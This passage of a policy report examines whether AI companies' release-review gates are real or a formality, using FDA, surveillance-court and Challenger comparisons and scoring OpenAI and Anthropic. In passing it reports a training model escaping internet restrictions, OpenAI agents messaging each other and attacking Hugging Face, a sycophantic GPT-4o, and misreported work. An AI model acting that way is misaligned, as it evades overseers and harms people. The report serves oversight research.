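The advisers opposed 29% of the drugs, while the surveillance court refused 0.03% of requests. These rates are a poor measure of how strict each body is, because the court has to rule on every application, while the FDA can choose which drugs to send to its advisers and tends to choose the difficult ones. A company could raise its committee's refusal rate by sending it only doubtful models, or lower it by including every small update.

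The FDA approved 142 of the 147 drugs that its advisers supported, or 97%, but rejected only 40 of the 60 that they opposed, or 67%. The second figure is a better test of whether the advice has any force, because in those cases the advisers opposed what the companies wanted. In the best-known case of the FDA overriding its advisers, none of the 11 who considered the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in November 2020 accepted its one favourable trial as primary evidence that the drug worked. The FDA approved it the following June, and three advisers resigned.

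Agreement between the advisers and the FDA doesn't prove that the advisers influenced the decision. Both look at the same trial results, so the FDA might have rejected most of the 40 drugs without a vote. Some of the 20 approvals may also have followed new evidence, in which case they weren't overrides. Outsiders can at least debate these questions about the FDA, because it publishes the votes. OpenAI doesn't publish its Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often its leaders follow them.

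### A launch that NASA had already delayed four times

Frequent refusals don't prove that a gate can be trusted, either. Before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight, in January 1986, NASA postponed the launch three times and called it off a fourth time on the launch pad, according to the presidential commission that investigated the accident. The reasons included bad weather and trouble with a hatch. Judged by the number of delays, the process would have seemed very strict.

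The seven astronauts died because of a fault in the booster rockets' rubber seals, which worked poorly in the cold. On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended waiting until the seals would be at least 53°F, the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. NASA managers challenged the engineers' evidence. Thiokol's managers then left the conference call to talk privately, came back and recommended a launch. Challenger took off the next day, when it was 36°F. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, told the commission that they had found themselves trying to prove that the seals would fail, and couldn't.

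The senior officials who gave the final approval never heard about the objection. To them, the launch looked the same as one in which engineers had found and fixed a problem. This complicates the case for deterrence, because a clean approval may mean either that staff repaired the fault before the review or that somebody persuaded the objectors to give up.

NASA also had a written rule against launching with the seal problem unsolved. The manager of the booster project imposed it in 1985, then waived it for six flights in a row. Counting waivers would have revealed more than counting delays, but top officials didn't know about the waivers either.

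The shuttle's 24 safe flights before the Challenger disaster were weak evidence too. If each launch had, say, a 1 in 25 chance of failing, 24 successes in a row would still have a 38% chance of happening. Damage to the seals on those flights was a much better guide to the risk. The commission found heat damage after four of the 21 launches at 61°F or warmer, and after every colder launch. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had made that comparison before the accident.

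The commission studied this launch because it ended in disaster, so the case can't show how often such a process fails. In hindsight, the cold also looks like a more obvious danger than it did that night. But the case does show that a gate can be strict about one kind of problem and give way on another. A committee that has delayed two models over missing paperwork might still approve a valuable launch despite a serious objection.

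### What to count instead of refusals

**Changes that the reviewers required** show much more of a gate's work than refusals do, as the surveillance court's 39% and 3% illustrate. The count needs a definition that the company can't adjust afterwards. If the SSC made OpenAI switch off a model's hacking abilities, that should count, but a reworded system card shouldn't. Staff could also inflate the number by asking for more than they want and letting the committee cut some of it, so a description of each change is more useful than a total.

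The court can count applications withdrawn before review because a proposed application has a filing date. AI companies change their models constantly, so without a fixed point of submission nobody can tell a withdrawal from ordinary development. The reason for each withdrawal also matters. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra would be strong evidence that its gate is real if management acted because it expected the SSC to refuse, but no evidence if the SSC learned of the decision afterwards. The Challenger disaster is a reason to record withdrawn objections as well as withdrawn models.

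**The length and cost of delays.** A formality can delay a minor model by ten days over a missing test. It should almost never hold up a flagship model for a month against management's wishes, since by definition its reviewers change nothing. If a real gate does this in 5% of reviews, and a formality appears to in 0.1% because outsiders sometimes misread what management wanted, one such delay in 20 reviews would favour the real gate by about 19 to 1, whereas a single ordinary delay favoured the formality. These rates are again illustrative, but the difference shows why Kolter's testimony would be much stronger evidence if OpenAI disclosed which models the committee delayed and for how long.

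**Faults that turn up after approval** come closest to measuring d, which is what outsiders most want to know. They are more informative when sorted by what the reviewers could have known. OpenAI's testers had already expressed doubts about the flattering version of GPT-4o when the company released it, so that failure counts more against the company's process than a fault that no test could have found. Small faults are especially useful because a company can learn from them long before a serious failure, as NASA could have learned from damaged seals on earlier shuttle flights before it lost Challenger.

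The number of known faults also depends on how hard people have looked for them. The court had approved all 29 of the FBI applications, and most of their errors became known only after the inspector general's staff asked to see the files.

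## Which tests separate a real gate from a formality?

Nobody can rerun a launch without its reviewers, so an outsider has to ask whether the reviewers could have changed the outcome and whether there is any evidence that they did. Ten tests cover most of this. Seven concern the gate's design, and an outsider can settle them from a charter, contract or safety framework if the company publishes it. The other three concern conduct and need dated records, because a company can ignore excellent rules.

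### What documents can settle

**A binding written power to stop a release** has to belong to someone whom the chief executive can't overrule or instruct. Otherwise the reviewers only advise and the chief executive decides. The evidence is a clause that names the body, gives it the power to refuse, and identifies anyone who can lift a refusal. A company can fake such a clause by not naming the body. Google DeepMind's framework once named three councils, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that a later version refers only to an "appropriate governance function", so outsiders can no longer tell whose approval is required.

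**Coverage of updates, limited releases and internal deployment** matters because a company can otherwise avoid the gate by calling a launch something else, as Microsoft did when it tried out GPT-4 on users in India. A good rule defines a release by who gains access to the model and what the model can reach. A series of small updates can also avoid the gate. If the rule requires a review when a model scores 20% higher on a hacking test than the previous version, five updates of 10% each would escape review, although together they raise the score by 61%. The rule should compare each version with the last one the reviewers approved.

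**No release without a recorded yes** means that a launch waits until the reviewers have recorded their approval. If they had only a right to object, Larch, the invented model from the first section, could launch on 1 March without any response from them. The record should predate the launch and identify the exact version of the model and any conditions. A company could fake this by getting one approval for all versions of Larch and using it for two years. The strongest evidence would be a technical lock that keeps the model offline until the reviewers enter their approval, like the one OpenAI's Control Room applies to research jobs.

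**Access to raw results and outside testers** lets reviewers judge a model without relying on the company's promotional claims. Reviewers need the right to read test logs, question the people who ran the tests, and order a new test from someone outside the company. A company that fakes this usually invites outsiders in but limits what they can see.

OpenAI's agreements with four outside evaluators in November 2026 show how hard such access is to judge. The evaluators can get source code, training data, monitoring systems and unreleased versions of models, ITPro reports. But in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee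 whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo Research, one of the four, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Zvi notes that Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can, however, disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Under the current terms, Apollo can probably catch a badly designed test but is much less likely to find a problem that only a worried engineer knows about.

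**Reviewers need protection from removal and must have no financial stake in the decision**, because a reviewer who would lose a seat or money by refusing a release has a reason to approve it. Evidence that a gate passes this test would be fixed terms, removal only for stated causes and by people outside management, and a public list of each reviewer's interests. A company can appear to pass by protecting people who don't control the decision. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company, but they directly choose only three of the seven directors, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. The Trust nominates the seventh director, who could break a tie, but it can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of a nominating committee that the founders will probably control.

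In September 2026, Not For Private Gain counted six of the OpenAI Foundation's ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. One was Adam D'Angelo, whose company Quora is a major OpenAI customer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* outlines rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods for outside evaluators. OpenAI hasn't published the details of the conflict policy for its directors, who have far more power over a release than the evaluators do.

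**Thresholds fixed in advance** stop a company from deciding what counts as dangerous when it already has a finished model to sell. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards for a "High" model to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but "sufficiently" leaves a lot to decide later. A threshold stated as a number or an observable event, in a document that predates the model's test results, would be better evidence of a real gate.

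Companies can weaken a threshold by deleting it or by making it vague. Google DeepMind once gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration in AI research. Its next framework mentions only "substantially accelerating" progress from historical rates. xAI put specific capability thresholds in a draft framework. In July 2025, it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and in August it removed the thresholds from the final version. The timing doesn't prove why xAI removed them, but outsiders lost a standard for judging the model.

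The last test of a gate's design is whether the company must **record overrides and report them** to people who can act on them. An override can be justified, since executives may have better evidence than the reviewers. But without a record, a company that has overruled its reviewers 20 times looks the same as one that has never overruled them. The rule should require executives to write down their reasons before the launch. They could avoid this rule if the reviewers withdrew their objection, as happened before Challenger's last flight, because there would be no override to record. The record should therefore include the reviewers' first recommendation as well as their final one.

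### What only records can settle

**Review before the launch date is fixed** makes it easier to refuse a release. Once a company has booked the event and briefed its customers, a four-week delay to work on a filter will disappoint everyone who planned around the date. OpenAI sent invitations to a launch party for GPT-4o before testing began, which is the sort of evidence that shows a company has failed this test. To show that it passed, a company would need to record when the reviewers received the complete safety reports and when it set the launch date. The absence of a public date proves little, because the company may be working towards an internal one.

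A company can easily promise reviewers **enough time and their own staff** in general terms, so Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI for specific numbers that outsiders can follow from year to year. Useful numbers would be the days between a complete report and a decision, the number of people who work for the reviewers, and the number of tests those people repeated. A company could inflate the staff count by including the people who write the reports, but they can't give reviewers a second opinion on their own work.

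Fast testing doesn't by itself show whether a gate is real. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports in 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety testing since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, a senior safety executive at OpenAI, said that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". Both can be true, since a computer can run in a day what once took a team a month. But automation doesn't speed up the reviewers' reading or their thinking about unexpected results.

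**The gate has changed at least one costly decision, and outsiders can check that it did.** This is the only test that directly measures what separates a real gate from a formality. The evidence would be a recommendation made before management's decision and a launch plan that changed after the recommendation, both seen by someone outside the company. A company could fake this by holding back a model that wasn't ready anyway, or by crediting the committee with a delay that management had already chosen. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra was costly but has no known link to its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), while the two delays the SSC requested were for other models and have no known cost.

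A new gate may not have faced a hard case yet, so it shouldn't be counted as failing this test in its first few months. That explanation becomes less plausible as reviews accumulate, especially if models that passed turn out to have faults.

Even a state can find such records hard to get. In its lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face, California complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and has published a detailed technical report on the attack. No court has ruled on the complaint, but it suggests that outsiders can't count on getting a gate's records after something goes wrong.

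### Which failures are fatal

Some failures make a gate useless even if it does well on everything else. Let c be the share of faulty models that reach the reviewers, d the share of those that the reviewers catch, and h the share of their refusals that hold. The gate then stops c × d × h of all faulty models. If c is 0.9, d is 0.8 and h is 0.9, it stops about 65%. If executives instead ignore every refusal, h is zero and the gate stops nothing, even though the three numbers still average about 57%.

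If reviewers have no binding power to stop a release, the gate therefore fails whenever executives disagree with them. It also fails for any release that the review doesn't cover. If a release doesn't need the reviewers' recorded approval, the gate fails when the company can also launch without telling them. If the company always tells them in time to object, the gate is weaker but doesn't fail.

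Poor access lowers d, especially for faults the launch team would rather not discuss. Reviewers who see only what that team selects may catch only honest mistakes. Weak protection from removal makes the gate ineffective if the chief executive can replace the reviewers before their refusal takes effect. In other cases it makes refusing harder, though a sudden dismissal would at least warn outsiders that something was wrong. Vague thresholds, an early launch date, too little time and too few staff all weaken a gate to varying degrees.

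However, a gate can work well even if overrides go unrecorded and it has no known costly decision. These gaps mainly leave outsiders without evidence of whether the gate works, although executives may also override reviewers more readily if they know nobody will find out.

### A score for the paperwork

The most thorough existing method comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the risk-management group SaferAI. They scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Each of these four groups makes up a quarter of the total score, and within each group the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important.

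A company gets 0% on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention the subject, 50% for a moderately detailed treatment with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency. The researchers published a quotation and their reasons for each of the 780 scores, so readers can see where they disagree.

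The overall scores were low. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54% overall and 75% in governance, where the median was 20%. Most companies could therefore improve their governance a great deal by adopting practices that their peers already use. These are some of the scores that bear on release gates.

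| Criterion or group | OpenAI | Anthropic | G42 | Microsoft | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 33% | 34% | 24% | 18% | 20% |
| All governance criteria | 35% | 49% | 38% | 25% | 12% |
| Risk committee of the board | 90% | 25% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 10% or less |
| Oversight body outside the board | 0% | 75% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Internal audit | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 10% |
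| External audit | 50% | 75% | 90% | 10% | 10% |

The G42 and Anthropic columns need some caution. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, as disclosed in the study. The study scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, which Anthropic has since replaced.

OpenAI scored 90% for a board committee because of a passage in its Preparedness Framework. That passage would fail the test of a recorded yes, because it doesn't require the SSC's approval before a launch. The study covered only frameworks, so a committee with the same text would have scored 90% even if it had never met. The study also didn't take into account the stronger halting power in the California Attorney General's memorandum or the overlap between OpenAI's two boards.

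Adding up the scores causes another problem. Governance makes up a quarter of the total and has six parts, one of which is board oversight. If the six parts counted equally, a company that abolished board oversight would lose at most about four points out of 100, and a longer section on encryption could make up for that. The total fairly summarizes how much a company has written down, but it can't reveal a fatal failure.

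The researchers acknowledge that they could not see how good a company's process is or whether the company follows it. xAI, for example, had promised to share its test results but released Grok 4 without a model card. A company can also do more than it had promised. All 12 companies scored 0% for a commitment not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, yet OpenAI later agreed not to remove Apollo's findings just because they were unfavourable. An outsider can still learn more from a low score than from a high one, because a company that scores well may break its promises, while one that has promised nothing has kept itself free to launch as it likes.

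### An auditor inside the company

Gomez and colleagues propose internal audit, which could examine a company's conduct. Publicly listed companies, banks and public bodies commonly have an internal audit function, which checks whether the organisation's controls work and reports directly to the board. At an AI company, a chief audit executive would propose an audit plan for the board to approve. Auditors could examine the models, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring), or the company's governance (including release gates, escalation and controls on overrides).

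According to the proposal, governance audits cost the least and delay launches the least. Their results also stay valid longest, because committees change more slowly than models. Testing models requires scarce experts, and the results soon become outdated as people find new ways to get past filters.

For a gate like the one Larch faces, an auditor could check the file to confirm that the approval came before 1 March. The auditor could then compare the staff group's first recommendation with its last and ask the engineers why it changed. These checks would settle most of the questions about conduct, but no outsider can currently make them.

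The company could employ the auditors, hire an outside firm, or have an employee direct outside specialists. An outside firm is more independent, but the company has to share its secrets with more outsiders. Gomez and colleagues favour the third option, in which the most sensitive material can stay with the company's own auditors. They also recognise that independence is difficult to preserve in a fast-moving company that its founders still lead. An auditor, like a reviewer, is less independent if the chief executive can dismiss them.

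If a company releases a major model every 110 days, an annual audit would also find a skipped review late, after about three more launches. Quarterly checks would find it sooner but interrupt the safety staff more often. Because the auditors report to the board, the public would learn only what the board chose to publish.

At OpenAI, it would matter a great deal which board received the auditor's reports. The memorandum requires the board of the business to have an Audit & Risk Committee of independent directors, but Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that the committee exists. On matters other than safety, directors on that board also have duties to investors. An auditor who reported to the SSC instead would give that committee some of the staff it appears to lack.

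### OpenAI and Anthropic against the ten tests

The OpenAI column covers the SSC, and the Anthropic column covers the process in version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decide. "Not met" means that the public evidence suggests the company fails the test, and "not disclosed" means that the public evidence doesn't settle it. The table has no total score because a strength in one row can't make up for a fatal failure in another.

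| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Binding written power to stop | **Met.** The memorandum lets the SSC halt any release, even one within OpenAI's thresholds | **Not met.** The RSO works for the chief executive; the board and the Trust can refuse only if marginal risk plays a major role |
| Coverage of updates, limited releases and internal use | **Not disclosed.** OpenAI hasn't published its definition of "safety and security" | **Not met.** A modest upgrade can launch before the next Risk Report, and staff can use a riskier model before the analysis appears |
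| No release without a recorded yes | **Not disclosed.** The SSC has an "approval right", but the contract is secret and the public framework has no such step | **Not disclosed.** The RSO approves "relevant" deployments, which may not include every launch |
| Raw results and outside testers | **Not disclosed.** The Foundation can ask for staff and models; what the SSC sees is unknown | **Not met.** Outside comments before a decision are usual but not guaranteed, and a formal review can end weeks after it |
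| Protection from removal and financial stakes | **Not met.** The Foundation's board can remove SSC members, and nine of its 11 directors also serve the business | **Not met.** The chief executive owns a large stake, and so does Jared Kaplan, the last known RSO |
| Thresholds fixed in advance | **Not met.** The framework had no safeguards for "Critical" models when GPT-6 Astra became one | **Not met.** Since version 3.0, executives have judged each Risk Report without a fixed commitment to hold back a model |
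| Duty to record and report overrides | **Not disclosed.** The SSC can demand reports, but no published rule sends it every decision made against staff advice | **Met.** The board and the Trust receive each decision on a Risk Report together with the staff's feedback |
| Review before the launch date is fixed | **Not disclosed.** OpenAI fixed the date first for GPT-4o; its practice with the SSC is unknown | **Not disclosed.** Internal launch schedules are private |
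| Enough time and own staff | **Not disclosed.** The directors are part-time, and no oversight staff are publicly known | **Not disclosed.** Outside reviewers get 30 days; there seems to be no public figure for the executives' review or the trustees' staff |
| A costly decision that the gate changed | **Not disclosed.** The SSC twice requested delays, but the models and the costs are secret | **Not disclosed.** Anthropic kept Claude Mythos from the public, but hasn't explained whether reviewers changed the plan |

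OpenAI could change most of its entries by publishing documents that already exist, though some might change to "not met". Anthropic has been more open about its rules, but they leave most releases to executives, so it would have to rewrite them to do better. The trustees, who are its best-protected people, are mostly not part of the gate. This may not bother a reader who trusts Anthropic's executives, but the tests are meant to work without that trust.

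### The smallest useful set of disclosures

Four disclosures would fill most of the gaps at both companies:

1. **The text that gives the reviewers their powers.** OpenAI would publish the relevant passages of its contract with the Foundation and the 2024 resolution on the SSC. Anthropic would explain which deployments are "relevant" and what happens if the chief executive and the RSO disagree.
2. **A release log,** with one line for every model that the company released, cancelled or gave to its staff.
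3. **The reviewers' circumstances,** meaning the staff who work for them, their financial interests, and who can remove them.
4. **A statement by an outsider** who has compared the log with the full files, and whom the company can't dismiss for an unwelcome answer.

The log would provide most of the evidence for these tests, and ten entries would reveal more than another policy document. Larch's entry might show that the reviewers received the complete reports on 8 February, when the launch was already set for 1 March, and recommended a four-week hold. The chief executive accepted it on 20 February, the engineers rebuilt the filter, and the reviewers approved the new version on 27 March, two days before the new launch date. A reader could use that entry to check the timing of the review, the recorded approval, the lack of an override and the length of the delay.

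Not For Private Gain, in its longer list of topics for OpenAI's first annual report, also asks whether OpenAI would still keep its old promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The shorter list omits this topic because, although it matters for OpenAI's mission, an outsider can judge the release gate without it.

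Some of what reviewers discuss should stay confidential. A detailed account of how testers got past Larch's filter would help attackers, at least until engineers had fixed the filter. Reviewers also need to be able to voice a doubt before they can defend it, as GPT-4o's testers did. They may keep quiet if they expect their words to end up in a newspaper or in court, as Ilya Sutskever's memo about Sam Altman did. Even the log could have this effect, because staff might soften a first recommendation if they knew it would become public.

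These are good reasons to withhold minutes, names and technical details, but they don't justify hiding the number of delays or the date of an approval. The company could publish the log six months late, when the launch date is no longer a commercial secret and engineers have had time to fix the faults. For details that must still be withheld, Apollo's terms with OpenAI offer a workable compromise, because Apollo can explain how any redaction affects its conclusions. An outsider who checked the log could do the same, so readers would at least know which entries they had to take on trust.

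## Should a company hold its own gate?

Better disclosure would let outsiders judge a company's gate, but the company would still decide which models to release. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, Jackson supported the decision but objected that a private company had made it. The developer with the best model wins customers from the others, so each has a financial reason to release early. Even if OpenAI holds back, Anthropic could use the delay to win customers, and companies that are behind, such as Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, have strong reasons to hurry. OpenAI's caution doesn't protect the public from another company's model. Jackson therefore wants governments to assess models and decide which are safe enough to release.

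### What insiders do best

Company reviewers see the evidence first, know how staff trained the model and can act within minutes. When a model in training got past its internet restrictions that September, someone at OpenAI was looking at the alert about 18 minutes later. A government office could hardly have responded that fast. Insiders can also add gates at points that outsiders don't see. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, writes that OpenAI required an alignment evaluation of GPT-6 Astra before more employees could use the model.

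David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, thinks the leading companies already have good reasons to be careful. In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he argued that a company would face massive liability if its product enabled a damaging cyberattack, and that customers already punish unpredictable models. He told Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, to slow down if they thought it necessary and to stop pretending they needed permission.

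Lost sales do discourage some faults. Customers would probably have complained loudly about an agent that misreported its work. But they lose nothing when the same model helps a stranger make a weapon, and a pandemic could easily cause more damage than the company is worth, leaving it unable to pay. The ability to react quickly also helps little if nobody uses it. OpenAI's September run continued for more than two hours after someone began looking at the alert.

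A company that slows down alone also risks losing its lead. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) puts Meta's open models about four months behind the best closed ones, so a six-month pause by the leaders might let Meta overtake them. Anthropic nonetheless postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though no incident forced it to, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. But Amodei calls such measures experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could drop them if a rival caught up.

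### Assessors who need the company's permission

An outside assessor doesn't share in the revenue from a release and may see problems that insiders no longer notice. Suppose a company's reviewers catch 80 of every 100 serious faults. If an outside assessor finds half of the remaining 20, then 10 reach the public instead of 20. But an outside review is of limited use if the assessor sees only the company's own test results, because the assessor may then miss the same 20 faults.

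Amodei proposed in September that companies let evaluators work inside them, with access like an employee's, to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to this, but neither has given evaluators quite that much access, according to Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. One reason is that even a company acting in good faith has trade secrets to protect.

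The company also usually chooses the assessor, and may pay the fee. An assessor who wants another contract has a reason to be lenient, and a company that dislikes one assessor's standards can hire another. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a partial solution. Each large developer would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would prevent "evaluator shopping", as The Decoder reports. Assignment is the more important part, because a company that can't choose its assessor can't reward a lenient one with another contract.

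"No financial ties" is hard to define. Sacks says that METR, which has staff examining OpenAI's training, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". *Against AI Regulatory Capture* says that some of Anthropic's early investors also fund AI safety groups, and predicts that the government's future advisers will come from nonprofits with the same donors. A shared donor gives an evaluator much less reason to be biased than a fee from the company would, and the bias could be towards strictness as easily as leniency. But strictness towards Anthropic's competitors would benefit Anthropic, so evaluators should disclose their donors as well as their clients.

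A deeper objection, from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, is that scientists can't yet determine a model's future dangers, so case-by-case review could leave companies continuing dangerously "with a stamp of approval" (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026)). This is a good reason to distrust a report that finds no problems, but it applies at least as much to the company's own reviewers. The burden of proof also matters, because an assessor who can't tell whether a model is safe should refuse it if the developer has to prove safety, but would have to let it through if the assessor has to prove danger.

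### A gate held by the state

Only a government can bind every rival within its territory, so that careful companies don't lose customers to careless ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) calls government control of releases "release gate regulation" and describes how it could grow out of existing reporting rules. A developer would notify the government before any training run that used more than about 10^26 calculations, and might later have to submit a risk assessment. Independent bodies would test the model during and after training, and regulators would decide whether to authorise its deployment. If the tests didn't show that the model was acceptably safe, regulators could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. If a company refused to take part, governments could stop it from accumulating advanced chips.

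The control over chips is the plan's best feature, because a regulator could use it before any harm occurred. The plan's trigger suits current practice less well. Belfield expected a few companies to carry out such training runs once or twice a year, but OpenAI alone launched 12 main language models in the 20 months to May 2026. Some were updates, and a rule triggered by a new training run could miss a version made by retraining an existing model.

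In November 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements. *Diario TI* gives the details:

1. A company would assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine each model, and regulators could block its training, internal use or release.
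3. Evaluators would work inside every frontier company, much as supervisors work inside large banks.
4. Staff could not use a much more capable model to develop its successor for an initial 60 to 90 days, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. An agency would set thresholds of ability, and a model that passed one without matching progress in safety could not go ahead. Amodei doesn't suggest any values.

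If Larch, the invented model due out on 1 March, finished training on 1 December and the wait began that day, staff could not use it to build the next model until between 30 January and 1 March. The wait would not by itself delay Larch's launch. It is meant to keep a company from handing its research to a model whose faults it hasn't found yet. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks the periods are too short, *Common Dreams* reports, and OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports him. Its agents left their first known message to one another on 12 May. OpenAI realised on 20 July, 69 days later, that they had attacked Hugging Face, and by then a 60-day wait starting on 12 May would have ended.

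A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further, banning AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pausing advanced development until federal rules exist. Amodei opposes a pause because an authoritarian state might then build such systems first.

Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) compares a state gate to drug approval, where laboratories experiment freely and regulators check a product before it reaches pharmacies. The comparison is useful, but it leaves out earlier reviews. An ethics board has to approve a drug trial before anyone takes the drug. The Hugging Face attack happened during an experiment, and a regulator that examined only finished models would miss that kind of incident, as would a company gate at launch.

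**Speed and expertise.** Sacks predicted in August that models would wait in a queue at a "DMV for AI", named after the American offices that issue driving licences, and said that drug and aviation regulators take years to approve products (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026)). Most of the time for a new drug is spent on the company's own trials, and the US Food and Drug Administration aims to decide on a standard application within ten months of accepting it. Even ten months would be far too long for OpenAI, which had 12 launches in 20 months, about 50 days apart on average. A 60-day review of one model would still be under way when the next was ready. A legal deadline would help, but lawmakers would have to choose what happens when the agency misses it. If the launch could go ahead anyway, review by an understaffed agency would become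 a formality, but if it had to wait, the agency could hold up a harmless model indefinitely.

Governments also lack much of what they would need to make these decisions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed OpenAI's plan for federal rules and found that the plan gave far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on thresholds, measurement methods or the institutions that would assess models. Most of these still have to be developed. Until they exist, a regulator would depend on the companies for its evidence, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) does.

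### Whose rules would they be?

Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he reasons that testing and audits are fixed costs that a giant can absorb and a small developer can't. If they cost $20 million a year, for example, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on them, and one with $40 million would spend half. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and approved no new major carrier in 40 years.

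Amodei and OpenAI both say the rules they propose would apply only to frontier companies, which largely answers the complaint about start-ups. But VandeHei and Allen note that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and modify them. Thresholds based on what a model can do would cover dangerous small models, though developers would have to pay for enough testing to learn whether their models were dangerous.

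Anthropic's lobbying suggests a different kind of capture. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported was an industry draft from October. According to *Common Dreams*, it would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. A company trying to keep out competitors would want a strict approval process, but this draft would have given the government very little power to block models. Amodei now says states should be free to set stricter rules. Bullock proposes writing the bill that the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it, which would be a fair test.

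The risk that companies will capture a regulator is a reason to publish its decisions and limit its discretion. It isn't a good argument for leaving the decision with the companies, since they would then control the gate outright. A government power to refuse releases would work best in addition to the other two checks, because the regulator needs insiders to find faults early and assessors to report what the insiders left out.

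### What the law now requires

Congress is unlikely to create such a gate soon. President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. After the November elections, Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). The Trump administration's main substitute is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It has no penalties, and companies don't have to publish their audit results (PYMNTS, *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*).

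The table compares the accord with the three main laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | New York's RAISE Act | US federal rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named decision-maker | No | The code requires defined responsibilities, but no named person | No | No |
| Outside review | No, but companies must describe their use of third parties | Yes under the code, with exceptions | No | Voluntary |
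| Records | Published framework; summaries of internal risks go to the state | Framework and model reports go to the EU's AI Office | Published framework | No general duty |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Yes; the code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days | Within 72 hours | No general duty |
| Protection for staff who speak up | Yes, for staff who manage these risks | Yes | None of its own | None specific to AI |
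| Can an authority stop a release? | No | Yes, but companies don't need approval first | No | No licensing power, though the government intervened in two cases in June 2026 |

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework (Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The framework must cover how the company reviews risks and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively internally, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). This implies that the company has some kind of gate, but the company can choose the design. A framework in which the chief executive reads a report and then decides alone could comply.

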